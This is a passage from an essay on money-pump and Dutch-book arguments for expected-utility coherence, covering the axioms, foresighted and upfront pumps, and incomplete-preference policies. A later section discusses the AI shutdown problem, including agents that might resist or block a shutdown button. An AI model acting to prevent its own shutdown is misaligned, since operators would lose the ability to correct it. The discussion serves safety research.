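# Do money-pump coherence arguments need an adversary that actually exists?

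## Money pumps, Dutch books and expected utility

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who faces it, after which the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable given the agent's own degrees of belief but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers and economists use both to argue that rational preferences and beliefs must have the mathematical structure that expected utility theory describes. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from the same examples that advanced AI systems will come to have this structure. Every such example includes an exploiter, called a bookie in a Dutch book, who offers the trades or bets, and most people never meet one. Whether that weakens the arguments depends on what they are supposed to establish.

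### Preference, credence and expected utility

To prefer A to B is, roughly, to be disposed to choose A when both are on offer. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, thought it most plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions, for which particular choices are evidence. On that view, a person can prefer one job to another even if nobody ever offers her either. An agent can therefore have the preferences that a money pump exploits even if no one exists to run the pump.

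A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Dutch-book arguments tie credences to prices. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek gives the usual rule that an agent has credence p in a claim if it assigns a value of p dollars to a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence ½ in heads values such a bet on heads at 50 cents and is equally willing to buy or sell it at that price.

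Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of an option X is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

Suppose a traveller can take a slow train that is certain to arrive on time (utility 8), or a fast one that arrives early with probability 0.7 (utility 10) and otherwise breaks down (utility 0). The fast train has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the slow one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls a probability distribution over outcomes a prospect. He states expected utility theory as the condition that there is some utility function u such that the agent ranks prospect X at least as high as prospect Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility. An outcome includes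 everything the agent cares about, so if the traveller dreads the noise of fast trains, that noise is part of the outcome.

Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as a theory of how people should decide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that classical economists often use it to describe how people do decide. Because the formula is the same, it is easy to confuse the two uses.

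### The four axioms and the representation theorem

Four conditions on preferences, the axioms, stand behind the formula. Preferences that satisfy them are coherent.

Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no preference between an apple and an orange, but does not regard them as equally good either, has a preferential gap and violates the axiom. If a penny is added to the apple, an indifferent agent will now prefer the apple, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent has without obliging it to form any. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill its gaps without violating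 the conditions that rationality does impose. A more practical objection is that nobody has an opinion on every pair of options. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that completeness requires only a procedure for comparing any two options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing a list of sums.

Transitivity requires that an agent which ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates this axiom if they can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefer three. The drinker would go from three lumps to one through swaps that each seemed even, and end up with a cup they like less, which is the problem Davidson and colleagues saw with such preferences.

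Under Independence, an agent that prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris should also prefer the gamble "Rome on heads, stay at home on tails" to the gamble "Paris on heads, stay at home on tails". Both gambles give the same outcome on tails, so that outcome should not affect the ranking. The same holds for any other shared outcome and any chance of tails short of certainty.

The last axiom, continuity, rules out infinitely strong preferences. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of C is small enough, and prefer B when the chance of C is large enough. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar.

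According to a representation theorem, if an agent's preferences over prospects with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function for which the agent always ranks those prospects by expected utility. Other theorems of this kind, beginning with one by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, derive both credences and utilities from preferences. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything or have a utility function stored inside it; its choices only have to fit the pattern. The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent may value, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy the axioms.

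The theorem shows what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to satisfy them, and its proof involves no trade, bet or exploiter. Money pumps are supposed to supply that reason by showing what can happen to an agent that violates an axiom. Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. Someone who would accept no risk of death for a candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the same sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That looks odd, but it is not a sure loss, because the payment removes a risk. His arguments also depend on one another. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for the full version of independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all the other axioms. A reader who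 rejects completeness therefore cannot keep the other arguments as they stand.

### The three-good cycle

The standard pump works on cyclic preferences, a crude violation of transitivity. In the 1955 paper by Davidson and colleagues, a cynical department head offers a Mr S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr S. prefers A to B because the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. He prefers B to C for the same reason, but he prefers C to A because $1,000 is enough to outweigh rank.

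In its simplest form the pump has three steps, and Mr S. starts with A.

1. The exploiter offers C in exchange for A. Mr S. prefers C and accepts.
2. The exploiter offers B in exchange for C. Mr S. prefers B and accepts.
3. The exploiter offers A in exchange for B and a small fee. Mr S. prefers A to B by enough to cover the fee, and accepts.

Mr S. now has the job he started with and less money. The exploiter has gained the fee and controls B and C again, so can begin another round. The exploiter can also charge at every step. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean collects $20 for each swap, or $60 a round.

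The fee depends on the assumption that anyone who prefers A to B would give up at least some small amount to have A instead. The fee need not be money. If the agent doesn't care about money, the exploiter must charge something it does care about, because otherwise the agent loses nothing by its own standards. The three steps also depend on the agent failing to predict its own later choices. They can work against an agent that judges each offer as though no other would follow, or one that compares all the available plans but ignores whether it would later depart from the plan it picks. An agent that predicts its later choices can escape by declining a swap, although Gustafsson constructs other pumps that exploit such agents.

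### The 0.6/0.6 Dutch book

Credences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability. No credence may be below 0, a logical truth must have credence 1, and if two claims are incompatible, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. A claim and its negation are incompatible and one of them must be true, so the credences in them must add up to 1.

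An agent with credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not values a $1 bet on each outcome at $0.60, by Hájek's rule. If a bookie sells it both bets, the agent pays $1.20 and gets back $1, because exactly one bet will win.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain returns | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Bet on no rain returns | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Agent paid for both bets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
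| Agent's net result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The bookie needs no view about the weather. Each bet alone is fair by the agent's own credence, because a 0.6 chance of gaining $0.40 balances a 0.4 chance of losing $0.60. Only the two bets together guarantee a loss. If both credences were 0.4, the bookie would instead buy the bets from the agent, paying $0.80 for the pair and collecting $1. More generally, by the Dutch book theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a net loss.

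The threat of a guaranteed loss would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if agents who obeyed them were just as vulnerable. Hájek compares this to warning people that they will eventually die if they break a rule, when those who keep it will die too. But in 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 may still lose money, but whether it does depends on the weather.

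The argument from the credences to the loss relies on two assumptions, both open to challenge. The first is that an agent's credence in an outcome determines the price it will pay for a bet on it. Someone who needs exactly one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly overpay for a chance of getting it, without any odd beliefs about the weather. The second is that an agent willing to take each bet singly will take them all together.

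### Where the examples came from

Ramsey set out the idea behind the Dutch book in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability". He wrote that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning better". He made this remark in passing, just after complaining that such a person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options, "which would be absurd". Bruno de Finetti reached similar results independently, and his *La prévision* (1937) established the term "coherent" for degrees of belief that are not open to a Dutch book.

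Davidson and colleagues credited the example of Mr S. to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, and the name "money pump" came a decade later. They too had another objection to the cycle, which they put first. They proposed that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the department head's trades as an argument from exploitation. Both founding texts therefore contain a case against incoherence that does not depend on an exploiter.

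### Two conclusions, and three ways for an exploiter to exist

People draw two different conclusions from these examples. The first, that incoherence is irrational, is a standard for judging agents and could be correct even if every agent fell short of it. The second is a forecast that advanced AI will become coherent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the explanatory website Arbital, discusses expected utility partly as a guide to what such systems might be like. Neither conclusion follows from the other, because a person can stay irrational for a lifetime if nothing corrects the fault, and pressure against a habit may remove it whether or not the habit was irrational.

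An exploiter can "exist" in three senses. It is possible if there is some possible situation in which someone offers the agent the trades that exploit it. It is capable if it is a real person or program that knows the agent's preferences and has the goods or funds to make the offers. It is actual if it really makes them. If no official at Mr S.'s university controls all three posts, his exploiter is merely possible. A department head who controls all three and knows how Mr S. ranks them, but would never take a bribe, is capable but not actual. The cynic in the story is actual because he does offer Mr S. the trades.

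Hájek observes that a bookie who doesn't know the agent's prices, even a bumbling or kindly one, could sell it a losing set of bets by accident. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is explicit that a "sure loss" is a loss only if the two sides place and settle the bets, so the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 keeps its twenty cents as long as nobody sells it the pair.

The charge of irrationality and the forecast may thus differ in whether they need an actual exploiter. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the charge with a merely possible exploiter. It treats the likelihood of ever meeting a money pump as irrelevant, and says it does not aim to show that preferences without cycles are useful. Usefulness does matter to the forecast, because something has to make AI systems more coherent than they would otherwise be, whether that is losses to actual exploiters, a designer's expectation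 of such losses, or harm that incoherence causes when nobody is exploiting anyone.

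## What a real exploiter could extract, and how an agent could refuse

Even if the department head really does offer Mr S. the trades, Mr S. may still keep his money. Whether he does depends on how the department head arranges the offers and how Mr S. chooses between them.

### What the exploiter needs

Besides having the three posts to offer and knowing how Mr S. ranks them, the department head needs a rough idea of how strong each preference is, because Mr S. would keep B if the last fee were too high. The offers must also come in the right order, since Mr S. starts with A and would turn down B if it were offered first. His preferences must also stay the same until the last trade.

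Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter not rely on information about what will happen that the agent lacks. An antiques dealer who buys a painting cheaply because the seller hasn't recognised the artist makes a profit, but the seller's preferences may be perfectly coherent. The restriction keeps ignorance from being mistaken for irrationality, but real exploiters have no reason to observe it. Since a trader with better information can also take money from a coherent agent, such losses give an agent a reason to become better informed but no reason to satisfy the axioms.

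### Foresight and the Upfront Money Pump

A− stands for job A less a small fee. Because Mr S. knows which offers are coming, he can work backwards from the last one. At the third offer he would hold B and would trade it for A−, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse the second offer and keep C. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leads to A. He prefers C to A, so he makes that one trade, then stops, and the department head collects no fee.

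Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump for agents with foresight. The fee comes at the start. Mr S. again holds A, and the dealings end as soon as he accepts an offer.

| Offer | If Mr S. accepts | If Mr S. refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | He keeps A and pays a fee (A−) | He gets the second offer |
| Second | He gets B | He gets the third offer |
| Third | He gets C | He keeps A and pays nothing |

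Mr S. would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. If he refused the second offer, he would therefore end up with C, and he prefers B to C. If he refused the first, he would end up with B, and he prefers A− to B. So he accepts the first offer and pays a fee to keep job A, which he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

Some pumps, including one that repeats each refused offer, require the agent to trust himself to choose rationally later even after choosing irrationally. The upfront version doesn't require Mr S. to have that trust, because the choice he would make with foresight ends the sequence. Suppose he could reach all three offers without a mistake. He would then take C at the third, which makes refusing B at the second a mistake. So he can reach the third offer only by making a mistake, and if he has made none by the second offer, he will accept B. The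 same argument, applied one step earlier, rules out refusing the first offer.

Given how he will choose later, Mr S. does best to pay at the first offer. Gustafsson accepts this and criticizes the preferences instead, because their cycle prevents Mr S. from having A for free. The department head collects the fee without giving up any post. B and C matter only because Mr S. expects to take them, so a bluff would earn the head just as much, although Mr S. would then be paying partly because of a false belief.

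Gustafsson needs a further premise, the Principle of Unexploitability, to show that making the payment is irrational. Suppose an agent knows what decision problem it faces. Exactly one plan amounts to walking away from all the exploiter's offers, and it yields X. Another available plan yields X minus something the agent cares about. According to the principle, a rational agent does not follow the second plan. In other words, it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. It is a separate question why this should trouble someone who is unlikely ever to receive such offers.

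If adding a penny to every option leaves Mr S.'s ranking unchanged, the department head can extend the sequence until he pays more than $1,000,000 to end up with A. Competition between exploiters might reduce what each earns, but Gustafsson points out that their victims would still lose their money.

Coherence would be poor protection if expected-utility maximisers could be money-pumped too. Some critics describe an infinite series of offers. Each offer adds to the agent's money, but an agent that accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that foresight cannot require an agent to accept them all, because if it would accept every later offer, it would lose money by accepting the first and should therefore refuse it. He only sketches what the agent should do instead. In any case, no real exploiter can make infinitely many offers.

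### Pumps for the other axioms

Some violations of transitivity involve indifference. The coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar has no strict cycle to exploit, but small charges can create one. If any charge is enough to break a tie, the drinker prefers one free lump to two lumps for a cent, and two lumps for a cent to three for two cents. They may still prefer three lumps for two cents to one free lump, because they can taste a difference of two. The Upfront Money Pump then works as before. The assumption about ties is itself a small part of transitivity, so Gustafsson also gives a second argument that uses gambles instead.

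A traveller violates independence if they prefer Rome to Paris but prefer a gamble on Paris to a gamble on Rome, where each gamble gives them the trip if a coin lands heads and leaves them at home if it lands tails. Suppose this traveller holds the Paris gamble, and before the toss an exploiter offers to go away for a fee. If the traveller refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer Rome in exchange for Paris, and the traveller knows they would accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to holding the Rome gamble, which they like less than the Paris gamble minus the fee. So they pay, although they could have kept the Paris gamble for free by refusing both offers.

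A related pump works against a common pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In Gustafsson's set-up, a coin toss will give such a person the 11% chance of $1 million on heads or the three-way gamble on tails, which are the options they like less. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to swap it for the alternative they prefer in return for two fees, and they would accept whichever way the coin fell. Before the toss, however, their overall odds are the same with or without the swaps: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The swaps would only add the two fees. The person foresees this and pays one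 fee in advance to be left alone.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses only something close to a money pump. Its victim gets something for the money, so he needs a second, weaker-looking principle to condemn the payment. He also acknowledges that one kind of agent violates continuity but cannot be forced into a sure loss by any series of trades. This agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. It compares prospects by their chance of the worst outcome and looks at the next-worst only to break ties. So even an exploiter with unlimited goods and perfect knowledge of preferences could not force every agent to conform to expected utility theory.

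### Refusing the trades

All of these pumps assume that an agent should choose based only on what it can still get, ignoring offers it has already refused. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and several of the proposed escapes reject it.

The simplest response is to consider all the trades together and refuse them. Gustafsson credits Frederic Schick (1986) with the point that an agent who knows the full set-up can see which trades are against its interest. This defeats the standard pump but not the upfront one, where looking ahead is what leads Mr S. to pay. Schick also suggested that Mr S. might prefer A− to B and yet prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A", in which case he can refuse the first upfront offer without going against any preference. Gustafsson objects that if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices would count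 as irrational. He would allow the distinction only if it were rational to care about it. Mr S. knows that he won't end up with a free A whatever he does at the first offer, so in Gustafsson's view he should treat its loss as a sunk cost.

An agent could also refuse through resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even where it would otherwise choose differently. If Mr S. resolves to refuse all three upfront offers, he keeps A and pays nothing. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how he might do this and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument. If Mr S. still prefers C when the third offer comes, refusing it means acting against his own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If making the plan changes his preferences, he escapes only by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cyclic preferences were flawed. If making the plan leaves him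 unable to accept later offers, as the ropes left Odysseus unable to steer for the Sirens, he has used an option that the original problem did not include, and an exploiter could pick a case in which binding himself costs more than the fee.

On two further accounts, Mr S. wants to be steadfast. If this is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on, Gustafsson replies that anything strong enough to govern his choices should have been among his ordinary preferences from the start. If he just cares about keeping to his plans, it is unclear why he should still care at the third offer, when the reasons for this plan have lapsed. On the last account, an agent keeps to a plan only while it doesn't prefer to depart from it. That can't help Mr S., who does prefer to depart, but it matters for agents with preferential gaps.

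Most of these objections concern whether Mr S. would be rational to refuse, and don't show that he would pay. Gustafsson says he is defending money-pump arguments "rather than money pumps as effective exploitation schemes". A stubborn Mr S. who turns down C while wanting it may be irrational, but the department head gets nothing from him. If exploiters were the only source of pressure, stubborn agents would survive as well as coherent ones.

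The same distinction applies to self-regulation, a rule that Arif Ahmed proposed in 2017. Under this rule, an agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead by permissible steps to a result it would never pick from the full list of available plans. Mr S. would never pick A− from a list that also included A, so he refuses the first upfront offer. Ahmed argued that even if such an agent is irrational, it avoids exploitation. Gustafsson correctly calls this irrelevant to whether rationality forbids cycles, but it is the main point when asking what an exploiter can extract.

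Gustafsson does have a pump for self-regulating agents. Suppose Mr S. holds a ticket that gives him an equal chance of each of the three jobs. The department head first asks for one fee to leave him alone. If he refuses, the draw takes place and the head offers to exchange whatever job he has won for the one he likes better (C for A, A for B or B for C), at a price of two fees. Mr S. would accept any of these trades, so refusing the first demand leaves him with an equal chance of each job, less two fees. Paying leaves him with the ticket, less one fee. He would never have picked either outcome from the full list, so Ahmed's rule gives him no reason to avoid one in favour of the other, and he pays the single fee. Self-regulation is therefore only a partial defence, whereas stubbornness would have protected him here too.

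### Agents with preferential gaps

Gaps in preferences are harder to dismiss as a mistake than cyclic preferences are. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life and that standard decision theory gives no guidance to people who have them. They think the theory should change to accommodate these people.

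Suppose an agent can't rank apples against oranges, even with a penny or two added to either. It holds an apple and a penny. An exploiter offers an orange for the pair, and then an apple for the orange. The agent has no preference against either trade, but if it makes both, it loses a penny. This is the Single-Souring Money Pump ("souring" is Gustafsson's word for making an option slightly worse). But the agent doesn't have to make the second trade. If it keeps the orange, the exploiter has given up an orange for an apple and a penny, which may be a bad bargain. As Gustafsson says, the scheme is an implausible way to make money.

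He builds a longer sequence, the Precaution Money Pump, to force the agent to pay. The agent now starts with an apple and two pennies, and as before, accepting an offer ends the dealings.

1. The agent may pay one penny and keep the apple and the other penny.
2. If it refuses, it may pay both pennies and keep the plain apple.
3. If it refuses again, it may exchange everything for an orange and a penny.
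4. If it refuses that too, it may exchange everything for a plain orange, or keep the apple and both pennies.

At the fourth offer the agent might accept and end up with a plain orange, or refuse and keep the apple and both pennies. It doesn't prefer the apple and both pennies to an orange and a penny, so a cautious agent takes the orange and a penny at the third offer rather than risk ending up with the plain orange. At the second offer it can take a plain apple or refuse, in which case it expects to end up with the orange and a penny. Again it might do either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving it with a plain apple, with no prospect of anything it prefers to an apple and a penny. So the cautious agent pays a penny at the first offer, although it could have kept the apple and both pennies by refusing all four.

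In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that stops this. Under it, an agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has refused the apple and a penny, for example, it won't later accept the apple alone, and the same applies to the orange. The agent can now safely refuse the first offer, because it will end up with either the orange and a penny or everything it started with. The policy never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it uses foresight. It does have to remember what it has refused.

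Gustafsson had considered something close to this in the last of his six accounts of resolute choice. He concedes that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doubts that rationality does. At the fourth offer, the only reason against taking the plain orange is that an orange with a penny was available earlier. It no longer is, so perhaps nothing would be wrong with taking the plain orange. But an agent can follow a rule that rationality allows but doesn't require, and if it can predict that it will, the exploiter cannot exploit it. Gustafsson would answer that whether the first refusal is rational cannot depend on what the agent will do later. That reply bears on how we should judge the agent, but it doesn't change whether the agent loses the penny.

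### Does the policy fill the gaps?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned a similar idea into theorems. Under the paper's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not previously worse than another currently acceptable plan. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The second condition goes beyond resisting an exploiter, because an agent can miss a gain when nobody is trying to exploit it. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference.

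Petersen proves that agents following the rule are invulnerable, whether they take the plan that looks best at each point or use foresight. For agents without foresight, the proof for uncertain situations assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for agents with foresight doesn't need this assumption. Foresight alone doesn't protect an agent with gaps, which can look ahead correctly and still end up with a dominated strategy under a standard method of handling ties.

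A rule that makes past refusals count might gradually turn gaps into preferences. Suppose an agent chooses an orange over an apple with a penny, and is then unexpectedly offered a plain apple for the orange. The rule requires it to decline, just as if it preferred oranges to apples. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves limits on it. If the unexpected choices involve no new options, no trammelling occurs. If new options appear, the agent may come to treat some gaps as preferences, but it can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are groups of mutually comparable options. In the example, the best apple deal and the best orange deal stay unranked however many choices the agent faces.

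Petersen was responding to John Wentworth and David Lorell, whose essay *Why Not Subagents?* argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies. Their argument treats such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences, and which makes a change only if no member objects. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Suppose one member of its committee wants as much hay as possible and the other as much water. A coin toss will decide whether the mule may swap one measure of hay for ten of water, or one of water for ten of hay. If each member vetoes the swap that would leave it with less of what it wants, the mule gets nothing. Both members should therefore agree beforehand to accept either swap, because the mule then expects to gain 4.5 measures of hay and 4.5 of water. From then on, the mule behaves as though it had a rate of exchange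 between hay and water, as an agent with complete preferences does.

The two positions are closer than they look. An agent following Petersen's rule would also reject the plan of refusing both swaps, since accepting both is better in each respect. But its preferences rule out no other plan. It could plan to accept only the swap that brings water, for an expected loss of half a measure of hay and a gain of five of water, because it can't rank that against the expected gain of 4.5 of each from accepting both. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the same agent might pick differently if given the same choice again, which an agent with a strict preference would not do. Wentworth also said he had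 never worked through the mathematics of the claim that a single agent would commit itself as a committee would.

The mule is drawn towards a rate of exchange because it would otherwise miss a gain. The argument doesn't involve an exploiter, and it would work equally well if the weather produced the swaps.

### Why AI researchers want agents with gaps

Thornley became interested in preferential gaps through the shutdown problem, the task of designing a useful AI agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. He proposes giving the agent preferential gaps between courses of events in which it shuts down at different times, so that it has no reason to give anything up to change the time. Wentworth's worry applies to this proposal, because an agent that settles on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then acts as though its preferences were complete,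 may stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agrees that starting with several acceptable plans does not guarantee a safe agent, and points to further conditions in Thornley's proposal that govern how the agent picks between them.

Part of the case for preference gaps is a theorem that agents with complete preferences will, under certain other conditions, try to influence the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) challenges one of those conditions, that the agent is indifferent to attempts to manipulate the button as such. If a human has asked the agent to shut down, an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between blocking the button and leaving it alone, because blocking it would disobey the request. If so, an agent might let people switch it off because it prefers to, and the theorem gives designers less reason to abandon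 complete preferences.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends gaps within a different model. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to realise a human's preferences and learns about them from signals. Every act in the game is paired with an instruction to shut down or not. "Non-Archimedean utilities" let one consideration outweigh any amount of another, which violates continuity. The proposal would therefore relax completeness and continuity, the two axioms that exploiters are least able to enforce. An agent with gaps can protect itself by remembering what it has refused, and nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for violating continuity.

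## Whether a merely possible exploiter shows irrationality

Mr S. pays to keep his job only in a hypothetical case. If his actual department head is honest, Mr S. can keep both his cyclic preferences and his money, and he may reasonably ask what is wrong with those preferences. Gustafsson answers that preferences which would force him into irrationality in the hypothetical case are irrational in every case. Several writers on Dutch books answer that the exploiter only illustrates an inconsistency that already exists.

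### From one possible situation to all of them

On its own, the Upfront Money Pump concerns a single situation. Given his preferences and how he will choose later, Mr S. would be irrational to refuse the first offer. He would also be irrational to accept it and pay, according to the Principle of Unexploitability, so he violates a requirement of rationality whatever he does.

To judge Mr S. in his honest department, Gustafsson adds the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. According to this principle, if a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then a requirement of rationality rules out that combination in every possible situation. An agent with cyclic preferences is therefore irrational even if it spends its whole life alone on an island.

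The idea behind the principle is that there is no rational luck. Gustafsson compares this to the debate about moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel took up in 1976. If one of two equally careless drivers hits a child and the other gets home without incident, many people doubt that chance alone can make the unlucky driver a worse person. Similarly, if two professors have the same cyclic preferences and only one works under a cynic, it would be strange to call only that one irrational.

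This is why Gustafsson can treat the likelihood of a pump as irrelevant. His case doesn't rest on the usefulness of coherence either, so he sets aside Derek Parfit's objection that cycles can have good effects and John Halstead's objection that bad effects need not be a sign of irrationality.

The exploiter must at least be possible, though, and some cycles may have no possible exploiter. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from just staying at home, so these preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. That completes a cycle, but no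 exploiter could offer him this last choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, Rome would not be the only alternative to home.

Gustafsson replies that the man may rationally care about being a coward, but not about what the alternatives were. Someone could offer him a choice between mountaineering and a stay at home that isn't cowardly, which makes the pump possible again. Like Gustafsson's answer to Schick, this reply relies on a judgement about which differences a rational agent may care about.

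### The bookie as an illustration

Before Ramsey mentioned the "cunning better", he called the victim's degrees of belief inconsistent because they violated the laws of preference. Brian Skyrms took up this reading in 1980 and treated the laws of probability as conditions for evaluating bets consistently "no matter how described". Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency. An agent has it if it gives the same thing two different evaluations at once and both guide its choices.

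For example, the agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a $1 bet on either. If it buys the bet on no rain at that price, it ends up 40 cents ahead in dry weather and 60 cents behind in wet weather. Selling a $1 bet on rain for 40 cents would have exactly the same results. So the agent in effect values the bet on rain at both 60 cents and 40 cents. The bookie sells it that bet for 60 cents and, by also selling it the bet on no rain, in effect buys the first bet back for 40.

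On this reading, the scarcity of cunning bookies in real life doesn't matter. Armendt says that objections which appeal to it "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates". He allows that the fault may be minor, and that a large enough reward for inconsistency could outweigh it. He calls it a flaw in the agent's judgements but not necessarily in the agent, who need not be confused or blameworthy.

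Hájek questions whether "inconsistent" is the right word. A chef whose cooking varies from night to night is inconsistent but hasn't contradicted himself. The two descriptions of the rain bet have the same payoffs, but an agent may not have noticed this. Hájek allows that such an oversight may still be a failure of rationality, at least for an ideal reasoner.

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani ties the fault more closely to logic. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. On Mahtani's account, an agent is likewise incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that together lose money under every interpretation of the claims being bet on. The two rain bets meet this condition, because the agent would still lose twenty cents if "it will rain" meant something else.

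### Christensen's argument without preferences

Skyrms and Armendt both place the fault in how an agent evaluates its options. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, places it in the beliefs themselves. A person who is more confident of having sausages tonight than of having sausages or pasta has made a mistake, whatever he wants to eat. Christensen imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences, and points out that they could make the same mistake.

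Christensen proposed that a credence "sanctions" certain bets as fair, meaning that it justifies regarding them as fair if other things are equal. An agent who dislikes risk, for example, might still refuse to place them. If anyone could work out how to guarantee a loss from a set of odds without checking any facts about the world, something is wrong with the odds, and if a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs. Christensen says that being open to a Dutch book is not a real practical liability, so his argument doesn't need a bookie. He offers it as intuitive support for the probability axioms, not as proof that violating them is irrational.

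Patrick Maher objected in 1997 that arguments of this kind tend to beg the question against the opponents most worth convincing. This can happen in the step from single bets to a set of bets. Someone who doubts that credences in incompatible claims must add up has little reason to grant that two bets that are fair separately are also fair together. Susan Vineberg's entry on Dutch books in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday case where they may not be. A man with four dollars who needs two for the bus might stake two dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he might then have to walk home.

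Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. Vineberg objects that this reintroduces preferences, because a simple agent's beliefs sanction a losing set of bets only together with its desire for money. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had tried to explain fair bets through a basic notion of advantage that didn't involve preferences, but Maher argued that this didn't work either.

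Another difficulty is that the usual argument takes part of its conclusion for granted. Vineberg credits Brian Hedden with pointing out that the rule for pricing a bet already assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 considers paying 60 cents for the bet on rain. It could gain 40 cents or lose 60, and if it weights each result by the credence it actually has, the expected value is

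0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60 = −$0.12.

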